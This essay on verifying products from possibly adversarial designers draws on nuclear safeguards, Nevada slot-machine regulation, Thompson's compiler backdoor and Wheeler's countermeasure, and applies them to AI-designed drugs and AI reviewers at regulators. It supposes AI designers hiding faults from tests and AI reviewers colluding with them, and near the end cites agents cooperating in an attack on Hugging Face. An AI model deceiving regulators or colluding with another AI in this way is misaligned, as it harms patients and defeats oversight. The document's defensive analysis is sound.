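The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in countries that have promised not to use them for weapons. A plant's operator and the government could be cheating together, so the agency can't take either's word for what is there.

The basic method is accounting. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they can measure in the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements could be wrong by 1%, 80 kilograms could disappear within the margin of error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also install cameras and put seals on stores and equipment. Before using its traditional metal seals, the agency records a pattern of random scratches inside each one so its staff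 can recognise a substitute.

At some plants the inspectors also arrive without warning. Suppose an operator needs 30 undisturbed days to misuse a plant, and inspectors visit six times a year. An operator who knows the dates can do this between visits. If the dates are random, there is about a 40% chance that at least one visit falls within the 30 days, while the number of visits and most of the cost stay the same.

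Nuclear inspections once had a serious gap. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger, voluntary agreement that lets inspectors look beyond the declared material, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take samples from the surroundings. Batch testing of medicines has a similar gap, because it compares each batch with the sponsor's declared specification.

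### Gambling machines and an inspector who cheated

Casino regulators must consider that a manufacturer, a casino or a player might rig a machine. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) lets the state's laboratory demand two working models of a new machine, take them apart and destroy components, all at the manufacturer's expense. The laboratory writes its own explanation of how the machine works. The manufacturer must then correct any mistakes and certify, under penalty of perjury, that the explanation is right. In drug review, by contrast, the sponsor explains the product and the reviewers look for mistakes.

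The regulator can also order a trial of up to 180 days in a real casino. The manufacturer can't alter the machine during the trial without written permission, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it. Later modifications need approval too. Nevada law lets the state inspect any machine, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions*, so an inspector can take one from the casino floor and compare its software with the approved version. Under the New Mexico Gaming Control Board's rules, a central computer monitors every licensed machine.

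The Nevada rules also cover outside programmers. A manufacturer must record which contractor wrote which software and keep that record for at least five years. If the commission finds a contractor unsuitable, it will not approve any new machine containing that contractor's code, and it can revoke earlier approvals if the same concern applies to them. Drug regulators seem to have no comparable rule for AI systems that design products. If a regulator learned that an AI system had designed a harmful vaccine, it would urgently want a list of everything else the system had worked on.

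Ronald Harris was a technician in the electronics division of Nevada's gambling regulator, the Gaming Control Board. A State of New Jersey record describes him as a specialist in detecting software and devices for cheating at slot machines. He allegedly wrote a program that put a cheat into the machines' chips, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. He reportedly hid the program in the equipment that the board's inspectors used to check machines, so an inspection could install the cheat.

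Harris was caught over a different game, keno. In January 1995 he and an accomplice used confidential source code to try to collect a $100,000 prize in Atlantic City, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*. Las Vegas Sun's *Ex-Control Board lab boss* credits the former head of the board's own laboratory with uncovering his slot machine fraud. Harris pleaded guilty in 1996, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison. A regulator that keeps secrets and owns special equipment therefore has to protect both from its own staff.

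### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could hide malicious behavior in a compiler so that nobody would find it by reading the compiler's source code.

The cheat first changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the computer's login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would find this change, so the cheat adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a new version of itself. The cheat translates the altered source code once and then deletes both changes from it. The source code is now clean, but the compiler in use still contains both changes and passes them on to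 every new version. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published an answer in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. Suppose compiler A is under suspicion, and its makers say they produced it by compiling its source code with A itself. Wheeler uses an unrelated compiler, B, to compile A's source code. The result, C, differs from A because B generates machine code differently, but it should do the same job. He then uses C to compile the same source code again. The output should match A exactly if A is faithful to its source code, but it won't match if A contains Thompson's changes, because neither B nor the source code contained them.

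Compiler B need not be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. The compilers must also produce the same output every time from the same input. Wheeler applied his method to GCC, a widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as the comparison. A match shows that the compiler does what its source code specifies. Somebody still has to read the source code and decide whether it is harmless.

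### Separating design, manufacture and testing

Volkswagen designed its cars and ran most of the tests on them, and Harris helped run the tests he subverted. Similarly, drug sponsors normally design the product, make the trial batches, and choose and pay the people who test it. A regulator could instead charge the sponsor a fee, select the laboratories and trial organisers itself, and have another company make the batches.

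There is some evidence that testers are more honest when they are assigned at random, paid independently of the company they test, and subject to rechecks. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, some pollution auditors were assigned to factories by lottery and paid from a central fund instead of by the factory. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully than auditors under the usual system, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

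The experiment concerned fraud, and an adversarial designer may not need false readings. Separation would still prevent it from influencing the choice of tests and from getting the practice results that a sponsor's laboratories produce. For this to work, the regulator would also have to require different software for design and testing. A company that uses an AI system to design a vaccine might otherwise ask the same system to draft the trial protocol and analyse the data, because that would be quick and cheap.

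Outside testers know less about the product and will make mistakes that its developers wouldn't. An honest sponsor could lose years to a badly run trial that it was not allowed to manage. It would probably be better to leave most development work with the sponsor and have outsiders repeat a few decisive laboratory tests and do the final analysis of the main trial. Even this would slow reviews, and if the regulator picked the contractors, companies seeking the work would try to influence it.

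### Making the product from its written specification

Another check, based on Wheeler's method, is for the regulator to give the sponsor's written specification to a second team, which makes a batch with its own materials and equipment. Orthogonal tests then compare the two versions. If they match closely, the specification probably describes everything important about the product. If they don't, the sponsor's version may contain something that the specification leaves out.

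As with the compiler, a match doesn't show that the design is safe, but it lets reviewers concentrate on the document, knowing that the physical product contains nothing the document doesn't describe. If some of the trial's volunteers received the second team's batches, the results would apply to the written design as well as to material from the sponsor's factory. The second team must not get its starting materials from the sponsor or its instructions from the designer's AI system, because then both versions could contain the same hidden fault.

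This is fairly easy for simple chemical drugs, which generic manufacturers routinely copy. It is much harder for vaccines and other products that come from living cells. Two honest manufacturers never make exactly the same vaccine, so the regulator has to allow some variation and would not notice a difference within that range. Written instructions also tend to leave out details that the original staff know from experience. Most mismatches would therefore be innocent, and each would take time to investigate.

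Sponsors would object to giving a recipe worth billions of dollars to a potential competitor. A public laboratory, or a contractor with no right to sell the product, could do the work instead. The regulator could also limit the requirement to products for which a hidden fault would matter most, such as vaccines for whole populations.

### Tests the sponsor hasn't seen

A designer can't select products to pass a test it doesn't know about. A regulator can get much of this benefit without secret tests if it publishes a long list of tests and chooses from it at random.

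Suppose the list contains 12 independent tests, each of which misses 10% of unsafe products, and the regulator draws three by lottery after the sponsor has submitted its final design. If a designer has found an unsafe product that passes six of the tests and knows nothing about the other six, the product has about a 14% chance of passing all three drawn. To be certain of passing, the designer needs a product that passes all 12, and finding one would take about a trillion candidates on average. The regulator pays for only three tests. The lottery also rejects fewer safe products from honest sponsors than the full list would. If each test wrongly fails 1% of safe products, three tests reject about 3% of them, while all 12 would reject about 11%.

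Fairness to sponsors is a serious concern, because a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a product and needs to know what standard the product must meet. Secret tests also give officials room for favouritism, a reasonable worry after the FDA bribery scandal of the 1980s. To be fair to manufacturers, Nevada publishes its technical standards, considers comments on proposed changes for 30 days and lets manufacturers file formal objections.

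The EPA strikes a good compromise by publishing the emission limits and withholding only some of the test conditions. In its letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker 2015), the agency promises conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". An honest manufacturer whose car meets the limits in ordinary driving has little to fear from such a test. The EPA Office of Inspector General recommends explaining the general parameters to manufacturers without revealing the methods. A drug regulator could similarly publish the kinds of harm it will look for, withhold some of the methods, and disclose them after its decision so that the sponsor can appeal. A failure should lead to further investigation, not automatic rejection.

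Once the regulator discloses a test, the next designer can prepare for it, so the regulator has to keep developing new ones. Secrecy is also difficult in clinical trials, because volunteers have a right to know what will happen to them. But many trials store blood samples. If the volunteers agree, the regulator can decide later how to test the samples, and may use methods that did not exist when the designer chose the product.

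### Simple designs from familiar parts

Engineers who worry about hostile software try to keep critical programs small, because a short program is easier to check. A regulator could similarly favour medicines that combine well-understood parts with as few new ones as possible.

Suppose a product has ten components and that any one of them, or any pair, could cause a problem. If all ten are new, reviewers have to check ten components and 45 pairs, or 55 possible sources of trouble. If nine have been used together safely for decades, reviewers have to check only the new component and its nine pairings, or ten possible sources. Regulators already reason similarly about seasonal influenza vaccines. Manufacturers change the virus strains almost every year but keep the rest of the process, so regulators don't ask for a new large trial each time.

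Singh, Zhou and Auclair (2025), in *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI*, imagine a product at the opposite extreme, a protein designed by AI models that has no natural counterpart. Computer simulations have replaced the animal toxicology, and nobody can explain in human terms how the models reached the design. A regulator that preferred familiar parts would ask for much more evidence about this protein than about a new influenza strain.

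Accepting only familiar designs would rule out some better ones. If a disease would kill 10,000 people, and a familiar vaccine prevents 70% of the deaths while a new one prevents 90%, insisting on the familiar one would lead to 2,000 more deaths. A ban on novelty would also have kept out the first vaccine of every type now in use. And a designer that knows reviewers relax when they see familiar parts could look for a harmful combination of them. The preference for familiar designs is more useful for deciding how much testing a product needs than as a reason to reject it.

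### Several unrelated products

If everyone gets the same vaccine, a hidden fault in it can reach everyone. A health service can limit a fault in any one vaccine to a fifth of the population by dividing people equally among five unrelated vaccines.

Dividing a population among several vaccines makes it very unlikely that a fault will reach everyone, but it doesn't reduce the average harm. Suppose each vaccine has an independent 1% chance of a hidden fault. With one vaccine, there is a 1% chance that the whole population is exposed. With five, there is about a 4.9% chance that at least one is faulty, but almost always only one, so the expected share of people exposed is still 1%. When a harm could disable a society, keeping it from reaching everyone matters more than reducing the average.

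Using several vaccines also makes a fault in one of them easier to recognise. Investigators can compare people who all chose vaccination but received different products, especially if chance decided who got which, instead of comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. The health service also has a replacement ready if it needs to withdraw a product. In 2021 Denmark dropped AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of a rare clotting disorder and continued its campaign with other vaccines.

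At an average phase 3 cost of about $119 million, four extra vaccines would add nearly $480 million for those trials alone. Each vaccine would also have fewer users, so a very rare side effect would take longer to show up. The hardest objection is that if one vaccine is clearly the most effective, giving four-fifths of people something else will cause illnesses that a single product would have prevented. Using several vaccines is easier to defend when they work about equally well. A health service could also get some of the same safeguard by releasing one vaccine in stages, but this would leave people without protection from the disease while they wait.

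The products' designs also have to come from unrelated sources. Five companies with different factories and brand names would provide little protection if they had all bought designs made by the same AI system.

### AI assistants in the review

Regulators have begun to use AI as well. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff. According to Singh and colleagues, Elsa summarises reports of side effects, helps review trial protocols, writes database code and identifies targets for inspection. It has raised concerns about accuracy, including a tendency to invent information. As of October 2025, the FDA did not use it to make regulatory decisions.

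An assistant can influence a decision without making it, for example by leaving an important report out of a summary, so that the reviewer may never look for it. Elsa's role in choosing inspection targets could also make inspections more predictable, at least to a company or an AI system with access to a similar model. The FDA can limit this by choosing some targets at random.

The FDA also relies on computer models as evidence about products. In *Automating FDA Regulation*, Marks (2022) describes an FDA trial of breast imaging that used 2,986 simulated patients, and warns that such methods could lower standards and hide industry influence. He recommends that independent boards judge whether a model is credible.

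### When two reviewers miss the same things

An AI reviewer could improve safety even if it made as many mistakes as a human reviewer, as long as it made different ones. Suppose a human and an AI each review the same 1,000 harmful products and each misses 100. If their mistakes are independent, only about ten products will get past both.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are shared, perhaps because both rely on the same published research. Both then miss the same 50 products. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, and two or three of these are the same by chance. About 53 products, or just over 5%, therefore get past both reviewers.

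| Reviewers | Harmful products that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One that misses 10% | 10% |
| Two that each miss 10%, independently | 1% |
| Two that each miss 10%, with half their misses shared | about 5.3% |
| Three that each miss 10%, with the same half shared | about 5.0% |
| The two with shared misses, plus an unrelated one that misses 30% | about 1.6% |

A third reviewer with the same blind spot as the first two adds almost nothing, but one whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs is very useful, even if it is three times as likely to miss a fault. A regulator that bought the most accurate AI reviewers could therefore do worse than one that chose for variety. The regulator could check how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap by giving them all the same applications with planted mistakes and comparing what they miss. This would reveal the overlap only for the kinds of mistake the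 regulator thought to plant.

The greatest risk is that the reviewer and the designer use the same AI system, or closely related ones trained on similar data. The reviewer would then be likely to repeat the designer's honest mistakes. If the designer meant harm, the reviewer might also cooperate with it, as hundreds of copies of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Removing AI wouldn't make reviewers independent, because human reviewers also share blind spots. Many trained at the same universities and read the same journals.

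### What the rules on AI cover

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Madaminov's *Regulating the Use of AI in Drug Development* describes the guidance's seven-step method for deciding how far to trust a model. The sponsor states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and what would happen if the model were wrong. The remaining steps are to plan suitable checks, carry them out, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough.

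Suppose a model predicts which volunteers can safely go home after a dose without being watched overnight. A wrong prediction could kill someone, so the sponsor would need strong evidence that the model works on people like those in the trial. Requiring such evidence is a sensible way to handle an unreliable tool. The difficulties the FDA lists are also those of an unreliable tool: unrepresentative data, reasoning that nobody can follow, uncertainty that is hard to measure, and performance that changes over time.

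The draft guidance leaves out drug discovery, so it doesn't cover an AI system used only to design the product. Singh and colleagues point out that the FDA evaluates the AI directly when it is part of a medical device, but evaluates the drug when AI was used to design it. They want regulators to oversee the whole system that produced the drug. The guidance was still a draft when they wrote in October 2025.

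In a 2024 paper on AI, the European Medicines Agency similarly treated drug discovery as a setting that may carry little regulatory risk, because a tool that performs badly there mostly hurts the company using it. This reasoning assumes that the tool makes honest mistakes, since a bad candidate will then usually fail in the laboratory or in trials and waste the sponsor's money. It does not apply to an adversarial designer, whose bad candidates pass those tests.

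In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. The principles apply more widely than the FDA's draft, from early research to safety monitoring after approval. The agencies ask companies to define each model's context of use, match their checks to the risk, document where data came from, involve people with relevant expertise and keep monitoring the model's performance. The principles are short and not binding. They address error but not the possibility that a company's AI system might be trying to mislead it.

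Regulators have a fair reason for not addressing intent. Even the companies that build AI systems can't reliably tell what those systems are aiming at, so an FDA reviewer with a drug application has little chance. But a regulator could ask for facts that would matter if the intent were bad. Following Nevada's rule for contractors, it could require sponsors to record which AI systems designed each part of a product, wrote the trial protocol and analysed the results. It could keep a similar record for its own reviewers. Sponsors would have more paperwork and might object to revealing their methods. The records would be useful even if no AI system meant harm, because a system that makes a mistaken assumption about one product may well make it about others.
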